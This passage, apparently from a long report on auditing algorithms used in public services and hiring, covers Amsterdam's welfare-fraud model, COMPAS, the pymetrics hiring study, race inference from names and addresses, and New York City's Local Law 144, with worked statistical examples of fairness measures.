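In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Tests of the first model had found the opposite biases. Investigations increased, but they were barely more likely to find a problem than when caseworkers chose whom to investigate. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent more than €500,000 on it. The register entry still includes the claim, based on tests before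 the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Investigations probably increased because more than half the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on so many suspicious cases tends to give ordinary applicants scores that are too high, so a threshold of 0.56 will flag too many of them. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold.

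The reversal of the nationality bias is harder to explain. One might blame the lower base rate among ordinary applicants, since the false positive share equals

(1 − p) × FPR,

where p is the share of a group worth investigating and FPR is the false positive rate. Suppose the reweighted model had a false positive share of 14% in both groups. With base rates of 60% and 47%, its false positive rates must have been about 35% for non-Dutch and 26% for Dutch applicants. If p then fell to 10% in both groups and these rates stayed the same, the false positive shares would become about 31% and 24%. Non-Dutch applicants would be worse off, the opposite of what happened. The fall in the base rate can explain the reversal only if it was much greater among Dutch applicants.

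The false positive rates themselves may have changed. Past investigations mostly involved people who had already aroused suspicion, so the people investigators cleared may differ from ordinary honest applicants. The mix of applicants may also have changed between 2021 and 2023.

The labels are another possible cause. The city admitted that deciding whether an application was worth investigating involved subjective judgement. A false positive here is an application that the model flagged but a person did not think worth investigating, so error rates can change when staff apply different standards, even if the model stays the same. The pilot was also biased against women and Dutch applicants, as the caseworkers themselves were. This may be a coincidence, or both sets of results may partly reflect how staff judged the cases.

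Chance may also have contributed. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 22% of the women and 18% of the men. The z-score is then 2.0, just enough for statistical significance. If the model wrongly flagged 11% and 9% instead, women are still 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the z-score is only 1.3. The reported ratio alone therefore doesn't show whether the gap was due to chance.

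The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. The article says a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' description of its methods says the model had fully replaced screening by caseworkers, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the second account is right, the finding that the model was no better than caseworkers comes from a comparison with an earlier period. Randomly assigning applications to the model or a caseworker, without telling investigators which had flagged them, would have ruled out several of these explanations.

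After stopping the pilot, Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, and Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, both object that nobody held the caseworkers to the same standard. De Zwart instead doubts that a city may legitimately use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do, and better error rates wouldn't resolve that doubt.

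### How far the trade-off goes

Lighthouse Reports argues that Amsterdam's difficulty was mathematically guaranteed, because if base rates differ, reducing the gap in false positive rates will "invariably" widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both. This claim is stronger than the theorem, which only rules out certain measures all being equal at once. Several gaps can shrink together if the model becomes more accurate for the group on which it had performed badly.

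In a hypothetical example, two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 20% and 40%. A model flags 140 people correctly and 60 incorrectly in the first group, and 240 correctly and 240 incorrectly in the second. After the developers find better data on the second group, the model flags 280 people in that group correctly and 120 incorrectly, while its results for the first group stay the same.

| Gap between the groups | Before | After |
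|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 32.5 points | 12.5 points |
| False discovery rate | 20 points | 0 |
| False negative rate | 10 points | 0 |
| Selection rate | 28 points | 20 points |

Every gap is smaller, though two remain. A city that only reweights its existing data adds no new information, and may well find that one gap closes as another opens, as Amsterdam did. But Amsterdam's result came from one model, and doesn't mean that every attempt to reduce one gap must fail by another measure. The harm to parents doesn't follow from the theorem either, because the theorem doesn't cover what happens to a third group when developers adjust a model for two others.

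### Tests that the city ran for the auditors

Amsterdam gave the journalists its code, documents and several versions of the model soon after they asked, but data protection law barred it from sharing individual applicants' records. Instead, the journalists wrote tests and sent them to the city, where officials ran them on the real records and returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports describes this arrangement in *The Limits of Ethical AI* and believes it was the first of its kind.

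These totals were counts of true and false positives and negatives, with applicants divided in eight ways: by sex, by Dutch citizenship, by Western citizenship, by full-time parenthood, by part-time parenthood, and by whether they were under 30, 40 or 50. The city ran the tests on three datasets (the original training and test data, the applications from 2021 and 2022, and the pilot) and on the model before and after reweighting. The journalists used these counts to calculate measures of fairness that the city had not chosen, and so discovered the widening gap in false discovery rates and the bias against parents.

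The auditors had to trust the city to run the tests honestly, since it could have sent invented figures. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this and found that the results largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. Auditors can also check that the totals agree, which catches careless errors but not carefully invented figures. For example, the numbers of men and women flagged should add up to the same total as the numbers of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants flagged, apart from missing entries.

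More seriously, the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. It failed to recreate the original split between training and test cases. If some training cases ended up in the new test set, the model would look more accurate than it was. The figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were the same. This looks more like poor record-keeping than deceit, because someone falsifying the results would probably have made the figures match. An agency could avoid these problems by archiving the data, the split and the code at each test, and giving the auditor a digital fingerprint of the archive.

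Having only totals also limits what auditors can check. A table for men and women and another for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants don't show how the model treated non-Dutch women, so the auditors would have needed another run to check de Zwart's warning. Even so, the method seems a good one for public agencies to follow. It gave outsiders error rates for each group, which Rotterdam's leaked data could not provide, and no individual's record left the city.

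Remote tests like these need data on clients' protected traits. If the agency doesn't have it, a national statistics office can sometimes help. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of the Dutch student grant agency, DUO. DUO's simple scoring rule gave higher risk scores to students who were young, in vocational education or living near their parents. DUO supplied data on the students, and Statistics Netherlands supplied totals by country of birth and origin. The audit found that the rule disadvantaged students with a non-European migration background. The government apologised in 2024 and announced €61 million in compensation.

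Holstege and colleagues also tried to find the affected students without any data on their origin. Their program groups similar students, repeatedly splits the group in which risk labels vary most, and then checks on separate data whether the most heavily flagged group differs from the rest. That group contained more vocational students and more students living near their parents. The rule used both facts, so an auditor could have learned this by reading it. Only the totals from Statistics Netherlands linked the group to migration background.

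### Barcelona's employment agency

The audit in Barcelona covered a whole hiring process, including the software. Barcelona Activa, the city's development agency, matches job seekers with employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform. In *Applied and Filtered* (August 2026), Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each linking one candidate to one vacancy. The agency cooperated, but neither it nor the auditors could see how TalentClue matched and ranked people.

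| Stage | What happens | What is missing from the records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Any review of its requirements for bias |
| 2 | The agency assigns it to an analyst | Any comparison between analysts |
| 3 | The analyst chooses search terms | The search terms |
| 4 | TalentClue searches its candidates | The matching method and the filters used |
| 5 | TalentClue returns some profiles | Who was left out |
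| 6 | The analyst draws up a shortlist | The reasons for each choice |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic data on the results |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only these two figures would have reported equal treatment, even though the share of women among those hired is one of the less reliable figures in the audit, because the agency doesn't systematically learn whom employers hire.

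The shortlists showed larger differences. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.786. The ratio was 0.829 for higher-paid jobs and 1.01 for lower-paid ones. It was 0.758 for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time jobs. Women were also matched to vacancies with a minimum salary that was on average €1,147 lower than for men. The gap persisted in 15 of 20 sectors, so women and men seeking work in different sectors does not fully explain it.

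Some of the other findings are much less certain. The shortlisting rate for non-binary candidates was less than a third of the men's rate, but it is based on 285 records, about ten of which led to a shortlist. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Galdón-Clavell counts 242 candidates from outside the European Union but also reports that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers, which is impossible with fewer than about 1,300 records.

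The statistical tests may also overstate the certainty of the results, because one person can appear in many records and a standard chi-square test treats every record as independent. This matters little for the largest gaps, but more for a ratio close to 0.8.

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall rate fell from about 18% to 9%. Galdón-Clavell can't say whether the process became fairer or only more competitive. But if both rates had halved, the gap would have been about 3.25 points, so women's position relative to men's did improve, though the cause could be a change in who applied or which jobs were on offer.

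The audit could not establish which stage produced the disparities, but the records show where some of them appeared. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, so their share fell when analysts reviewed the profiles. The salary gap already existed among the matched candidates, so it arose earlier and could have come from the analysts' search terms, TalentClue's ranking or the pool of registered candidates.

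Knowing where a gap appeared isn't enough to tell whether it was justified. The data contained no information on skills or work experience, and 24% of the records lacked the candidate's sex. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts do the matching. But candidates may have stated preferences in their profiles, or differed in experience. The analysts also shortlisted candidates with higher education about 40% less often than high school graduates, perhaps because many of the jobs were entry-level. Women were over-represented in several of the more educated groups, which could have lowered their shortlisting rate without anyone considering their sex.

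More direct discrimination was also possible, because TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age. The agency kept no record of when analysts used these filters. With a log of searches and filters, the auditors could have repeated each search without the filter and counted the women it had removed.

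## Records of real decisions: what happened to the people assessed

The Barcelona audit used records from one agency, so it couldn't show how the same people fared elsewhere. Records from a software vendor can show this, because many employers send their applicants through the same system.

An auditor who submits invented applications learns how a system treats them, but the harm to real people also depends on who applies, for which jobs, how often, and what cutoff the employer sets. Suppose a hiring test gives lower scores to people with slow reactions, who tend to be older. An employer with few older applicants will reject hardly any of them, while one where they make up half the applicants may reject hundreds. Without records of real decisions, the auditor can't tell how many older applicants each employer rejected.

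### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

The best-known audit of this kind concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that the program based its scores on 137 questions and that its developer, Northpointe, kept the calculation secret. The journalists obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compares the scores of more than 10,000 defendants with what they did over the next two years. The table gives the main results, with a medium or high score counted as a prediction of reoffending.

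| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe replied that a fair score should mean the same thing for everyone, and that a defendant labelled risky was about equally likely to reoffend whether Black or white. Researchers call the standard ProPublica used "error rate balance" and the one Northpointe used "predictive parity". The two sides mostly disagreed about which standard mattered. Chouldechova's identity shows that, because the two groups reoffended at different rates, no score can meet both standards exactly unless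 it never flags anyone wrongly.

The records counted people as having reoffended if the police arrested them again, so if officers arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the table overstates how often Black defendants reoffended. According to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*, only 20% of the people the program predicted would commit violent crimes did so, compared with 61% for crime of any kind.

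ProPublica published its data, so other researchers could check its work. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists had applied the two-year cutoff correctly only to people who did not reoffend. They had therefore kept too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake inflated positive predictive values but barely affected false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

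### Four million applications

Private companies rarely release records of real decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records obtained from pymetrics, whose game-based hiring tests had passed a code audit in 2020. The records cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

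The software gave each application a score from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score below 0.5 as a rejection. Some employers used finer categories, and recruiters could interview people the software had not recommended. But the average position attracted 2,404 applications, so recruiters probably didn't look at many of those people's applications.

| Group | Recommended, all positions together | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
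|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |

When all positions are pooled, every group passes the four-fifths rule. The selection rate for Black applicants is 0.90 times the white rate, and the rate for Asian applicants is 0.91 times the white rate. In an earlier analysis, pymetrics' own researchers pooled the data this way and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny.

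Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because American guidelines apply the rule job by job. They used the stricter definition of adverse impact, which requires a disparity to be both large and statistically significant. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race, so the 10.62% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, that they could test for Black applicants.

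In the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants, the software would have recommended 11,513 more of the 39,986 Black applications if it had recommended them at the rate of the most selected group. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 of 115,317 applications, or 25 points.

These positions received a disproportionate share of applications, partly because a gap is more likely to be statistically significant where there are many applicants. Shares of applications are easy to mistake for shares of people. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to such positions, but the paper's figure for people is 30.7%.

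The study also covered groups defined by both race and sex, which the code audit had left out. About 44% of applications from Black women and 35% of those from Black men went to positions with adverse impact on their group. Both figures exceed the 26% for Black applicants as a whole, partly because the researchers compared each group with the one selected at the highest rate among eight groups instead of four. The study found little sign of disparity by sex alone, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one.

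### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two positions.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate divided by white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Second position | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 2.0 |
| Both together | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.0 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, although each position strongly favours one group. The advantage Black applicants have for the second job does not help a Black applicant who wants the first.

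Pooling data across positions can also hide a disparity that exists in every position. Suppose the software recommends 80% of white and 60% of Black applicants for an easy position, and 40% and 30% for a hard one. The rate for Black applicants is 0.75 times the rate for white applicants in both. If 80 of 100 Black applicants choose the easy position and 80 of 100 white applicants choose the hard one, the software recommends 54 Black applicants and 48 white ones, so it appears to favour Black applicants when the data are pooled.

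Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that opposite disparities cancelling out was "roughly the pattern we found". Something must have offset Black applicants' losses in the 82 positions, because closing the gap there would have raised their overall rate from 52.5% to about 60%, above the white rate. But in the published figures only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants, so full reversals like the one in the table were rare. Smaller advantages for Black applicants in other positions could have made up the difference, or Black applicants may have applied more often where most people pass.

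Pooling can also create a disparity that no single decision-maker caused. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied for graduate study. When statisticians compared men and women within each department, most of the gap disappeared, because women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. An auditor should therefore compare people within the unit where someone makes the decision, which in hiring is usually the position.

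### Correcting for hundreds of tests

The more positions an auditor tests, the more false alarms there will be. At the usual threshold, a fair position has about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant gap against a given group, so 772 fair positions would produce about 19 such gaps. Bommasani and colleagues allowed for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction:

1. For each position, calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference.
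2. Rank the positions from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Find the last position in the ranking whose p-value is no greater than (k/m) × 0.05, where k is its rank and m is the number of tests.
4. Count that position and all those ranked before it as significant.

With 772 tests, the position ranked first needs a p-value below about 0.00006 to qualify by itself, and the one ranked 80th needs a p-value below about 0.005. The correction is designed so that, on average, no more than 5% of the significant gaps are false alarms. For the 82 positions, that limit would be about four.

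The next table shows the effect for Black applicants in several occupations. The average ratio is the researchers' figure for all positions in an occupation.

| Occupation | Average ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 9 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 24 | 16 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 15 | 8 |
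| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 5 | 2 |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 41 | 5 | 3 |
| All positions, including others | 0.84 | 772 | 136 | 82 |

Even an auditor who grouped positions by occupation would have missed most of the adverse impact, since only architecture and engineering had an average ratio below 0.8. The correction has the largest effect for Hispanic applicants, reducing the number of positions with adverse impact from 46 to 6.

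A researcher who wants to know how common adverse impact is should use the corrected count. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may matter just as much to a regulator, who can choose to investigate a particular employer. If that employer has only one position, the regulator is running only one test.

Another source of exaggeration remains after the correction. The four-fifths rule compares each group with the group that had the highest rate, and in a position with few applicants, a group can have the highest rate by chance. That is why even white applicants, who had the highest rate overall, had an average ratio of 0.96 instead of 1.

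### People rejected by every position

The pymetrics records show whether the same people were rejected repeatedly, which group comparisons can't, because each applicant had a single identification number across all employers. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the software rejected 4%, or about 21 people, for all ten. With so few people, the sampling error alone is around two percentage points. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, the software rejected 10%, or roughly 3,600 people, for all four.

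Some applicants will fail everywhere by chance, so the researchers calculated how many would do so if the decisions were independent. For a person who applies to k positions, that probability is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ),

where s₁ to sₖ are the positions' selection rates. If three positions reject 40%, 50% and 30% of applicants, the result is 6%. Averaging over all applicants gives the independence baseline. In the pymetrics data, the observed rate was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. As a rough guide, four independent decisions that each rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in these data, would all go against about 3% of people, not 10%.

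The most obvious cause is that several employers use the same model. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that employers shared, but very few people applied to two employers with the same one. More often, different models used the same information about an applicant. Applicants played the games once, and pymetrics reused their results for up to 330 days. If two models put similar weight on reaction speed, for example, a person who was slow on the day would do badly with both. Someone who played while ill could have that result used in every application for most of a year.

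For comparison, the researchers applied the same method to a large correspondence study in which Kline and colleagues sent fictitious applications to 108 companies. In that study, the share of applicants whom every company ignored closely matched the baseline. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the extra rejections may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally attractive, whereas real applicants differ a great deal in ability. If ten employers independently recognised the same weak candidate, they would all reject that person, and the rate of total rejection would exceed the baseline even without shared software. The method also treated applications with the same name and personal traits as coming from one applicant, even if other details differed.

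The 4% figure for pymetrics is high because the software recommended more than half of all applications, so ten failures in a row should have been very rare. The same rate would not be high in the correspondence study, where companies contacted only about a quarter of applicants and the baseline for ten failures in a row was 6.4%.

### Running 939 people through 495 models

Records cover only the positions people applied for. Those who were rejected everywhere may have applied for unsuitable jobs. They may also be over-represented among people with many applications, because those who find work stop applying. In the extreme case where everyone stops at their first success, people who reach a tenth application have already been rejected nine times, and many will be rejected again even if all the decisions are independent.

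An auditor can check both explanations if the software still works, because models like those of pymetrics always give the same output for the same input. At the researchers' request, pymetrics scored 1,000 random applicants with every model it could still run. This produced results for 939 people on 495 models. Every person got a recommendation from at least 52 models, about a tenth of the total.

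Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. For each person, they listed the models that had assessed that person, plus any model that shared at least one applicant with one of them. This expanded the average list from 1.23 models to 145. They then drew models at random from each list and measured the share of people who failed every model drawn. That share fell below 0.1% only after 25 draws, compared with the 10 it would have taken if the decisions had been independent.

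In the simulation nobody stops applying after a success, so stopping early can't explain the excess. Differences in ability still could, because good candidates would do well on many models and weak ones badly. The simulation also can't show that nobody in the full dataset would fail everywhere. By the rule of thumb for clean samples, finding no such person among 939 is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would be more than 10,000 of the 3.4 million applicants.

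### Why pymetrics passed the 2020 code audit

The code audit, published in 2021, and the study of records examined different things.

| | Code audit | Study of records |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did pymetrics apply the four-fifths rule before release, as it claimed? | Whom did the released models recommend? |
| People in the test | More than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each group | Real applicants who had stated their race |
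| Unit | A model | A position |
| Period | Summer 2020 | December 2018 to December 2022 |

A model can pass the first test and fail the second with no fault in the code, because an employer's applicants can differ from the test group. Suppose a model recommends 55% of white and 48% of Black players in the company's test group, a ratio of 0.87. An investment bank then uses the same model, and its white applicants play more like the bank's current staff than white players in general do. The model recommends 66% of them and still 48% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.73.

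The code audit could not establish whether the test group resembled real applicants, which may explain why the two results differ. The difference could also arise because the records include models older than the projects the auditors sampled, and some that pymetrics had customised for clients. The five random projects were also too few to rule out faults in other projects.

The company's own yearly tests on real applicants would have been its best chance to notice the disparities. Wilson and colleagues did not audit those tests, and neither paper reports their results.

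Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Fortune's request for comment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for customers, describes a yearly audit of pymetrics by an outside firm under New York City's hiring law, but does not respond to the study. Under the data agreement, the company could also have the researchers' publications describe any work to fix the problems, but the paper describes none.

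That agreement let pymetrics remove confidential information from the paper but not change or block the findings. It also barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete it when their access ended, on 31 December 2025. Other researchers therefore can't look for mistakes the way Barenstein did with ProPublica's data.

### What the records can't show

About 60% of the applicants had no race on record, although pymetrics had told the code auditors that more than 75% of players completed its survey. The figures may differ because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that the missing data made them undercount the people and positions affected. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low. Suppose that, among applicants who stated their race, 60 of 100 white applicants and 45 of 100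 Black applicants are recommended for a position, a ratio of 0.75. If 60 of another 100 Black applicants who did not state their race were also recommended, the true ratio is about 0.88.

The records also contain no measure of how well anyone would have done the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, the federal employment regulator, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening tool under American civil rights law is whether it measures what the job requires. A disparity can justify an investigation, but an employer may still be able to show that the test is job-related. Bommasani and colleagues also could not tell whether pymetrics could have built a less discriminatory model that worked equally well.

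Bana suggests that employers regularly let a random sample of applicants skip the screening and see how they perform. This would show whether the people the software rejects are worse at the job, and help settle whether those who fail everywhere are weak candidates or unlucky ones.

The cause of the racial gaps is also unknown, and Bana stresses that the study has no causal evidence. She guesses that some of the behaviour the games measure differs between racial groups. One game tests appetite for risk by having people inflate balloons, and she notes that someone who has been poor may see risk differently. Each model also learns from an employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse.

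American law doesn't cover all these applicants. Of those who gave a country, only about 35% lived in the United States, and the most common city was London. The four-fifths rule is still a consistent measure, but many of the 82 positions may fall outside the law it comes from. The results also concern only one vendor, which uses games, and may not apply to software that reads résumés.

Even where American law applies, it isn't settled who is responsible. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Bana's view that the legal risk falls on the employer, not the vendor. But the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* has allowed claims against Workday, the vendor, to go ahead. The man who brought the lawsuit says that companies using Workday's software passed him over for more than 100 positions.

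### Inferring race from names and addresses

When records don't state people's race, auditors can ask them, link the records to official data, as the Dutch student grant audit did, or estimate race from other information. The pymetrics researchers could not estimate race because they did not have applicants' names. Estimating race is common in lending because American law generally bars lenders from asking about it except for mortgages.

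The standard American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from their surname and neighbourhood. For each racial group, the auditor multiplies the share of people with that surname who belong to the group by the share of the group that lives in the neighbourhood. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and the neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The products are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Dividing 1.6 by their sum, 2.2, gives a 73% probability that the person is Black. The method assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

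The auditor can then assign everyone to their most likely group, or count this person as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one. Individual errors matter less than whether they are related to the outcome. If they are random, they make a gap look smaller, as in the British regulator's findings on recruitment software. With two groups of equal size and a share e of each assigned to the other,

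measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap.

If an auditor measures a gap of 9 points and knows that 20% of the guesses are wrong in each group, the true gap is 9/0.6 = 15 points.

Errors in classifying race can make a gap look larger when they are related to the outcome. Suppose a lender approves 60% of its 1,000 white applicants. It approves 40% of the 700 Black applicants who live in mostly Black areas, and 60% of the 300 who live in mostly white areas. The true approval rate for Black applicants is 46%, which is 0.77 times the white rate. If the method classifies everyone by neighbourhood, it counts the 300 Black applicants in mostly white areas as white. The measured rates are then 40% for Black applicants and 60% for white applicants, a ratio of 0.67.

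The auditor can't tell from the estimates alone which kind of error is present. The best safeguard is to ask a random sample of people for their race and compare their answers with the guesses, separately for those the system accepted and those it rejected.

### Getting hold of the records

ProPublica could get the COMPAS scores through public records law because a public agency held them. That law doesn't cover a private employer's hiring data. In a lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over records, but the plaintiff usually needs a plausible case first, and the evidence may stay confidential. The EEOC collects yearly figures on the race and sex of employees at companies with at least 100 staff. These are totals for people who got jobs, so they can't show that the same person was rejected by ten companies. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers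 to obtain vendors' databases, which can show these repeated rejections.

They also suggest that legislators consider giving researchers a right to such data, and point to the European Union's Digital Services Act as a model. Under the act, independent researchers can apply to a national regulator for access to the internal data of online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU, to study systemic risks such as discrimination. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken its security.

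The legal right to data under the EU's Digital Services Act has not guaranteed researchers prompt access. The Act's rules began to apply to the largest platforms in 2023, but researchers could not request internal data until October 2025, when the detailed procedure took effect. Access to public data doesn't require that procedure, but in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers.

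A researcher could use the Act to study job recommendations on LinkedIn, which is large enough to qualify. The Act does not cover a vendor like pymetrics, because the company sells screening software to employers and had only 3.4 million applicants worldwide in four years. A similar law for hiring would need a much lower size threshold, perhaps based on the number of applicants a vendor screens.

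Such a law would also have to specify the quality of the data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health insurance coverage. They found that common ways of protecting privacy, such as removing details or anonymising individual records, could make comparisons between groups much less reliable. They warn that a company can appear cooperative by releasing data too poor to reveal a disparity. Auditors can't detect systemic rejection at all unless each applicant has a consistent identifier in the data. A vendor could replace names with random codes, as long as each person kept the same code at every employer.

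Zaccour and colleagues also argue that disputes over method, like the one about COMPAS, result largely from poor access, and that better access could avoid them. That seems too optimistic in this case. More data might have exposed the error in the two-year cutoff sooner, but it wouldn't have settled whether to prefer error rate balance or predictive parity.

Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage vendors from sharing data or from asking applicants about race. A right of access would solve only the first problem. If a vendor never asks about race, researchers can't compare racial groups even with all of its records, so legislators would also have to decide whether vendors must collect that information.

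## Audits required by law: how New York City's rule has worked

Organisations can refuse most of the audits described so far, or keep their records private. Local Law 144 gives employers in New York City less choice. The city council passed it in 2021 and enforcement began on 5 July 2023, making New York the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software.

### What the law requires

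Employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in New York City unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains in its Q&A *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law covers only software that uses machine learning, statistics or artificial intelligence to help assess applicants or staff seeking promotion, and that substantially assists or replaces human discretion.

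According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer meets that last condition if it relies only on the software's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors. For example, the law applies if an employer gives a program's score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, but it normally doesn't if the employer weighs all three equally.

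The law covers screening at any stage, not just the final decision, but it applies only to people who have applied for a specific job. It probably wouldn't cover software that searches a résumé database for potential candidates, as in Barcelona.

An auditor doesn't count as independent if they work for the employer or the vendor, helped develop, distribute or use the software, or have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The city does not license or approve auditors. The employer, not the vendor, is responsible for having the audit done, though a vendor may commission an audit and share it with its customers.

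At a minimum, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. The pymetrics code audit left out these combinations. The auditor may omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must publish a summary with these figures, the source of the data, the number of people whose group is unknown and the date it began using the software. It must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the software on them.

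The auditor should normally use records of the software's real decisions. These records may come from several employers that use the same software, even for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on such a pooled audit only if it contributed its own records or is using the software for the first time. If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The department has not set a standard for significance or for test data, and requires only an explanation. It forbids auditors to guess people's race or sex.

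The law sets no passing score. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.5 may publish the result and keep using the software, though other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers that skip the audit risk a civil penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

These duties appear unchanged in 2026. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) described the same annual audit, public summary and notice. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees.

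### Scores above the median

Many programs give each applicant a score and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median for all applicants, and divides it by the highest group's rate. An earlier draft of the rules compared the groups' average scores. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither version can reliably detect bias, because each ignores most of the distribution of scores. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits.

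Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, it interviews about 12.2% of the men and 7.8% of the women, a ratio of 0.64. The published ratio of 0.82 would be correct, but it would describe a cutoff the employer doesn't use.

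The rules leave other choices to the auditor too. Cen and Alur note that the rules don't specify how the auditor should get access to the software, what further evidence to collect or how to interpret it. They also don't specify whether the audit covers the software alone or the whole decision it feeds into.

### Searching employers' websites

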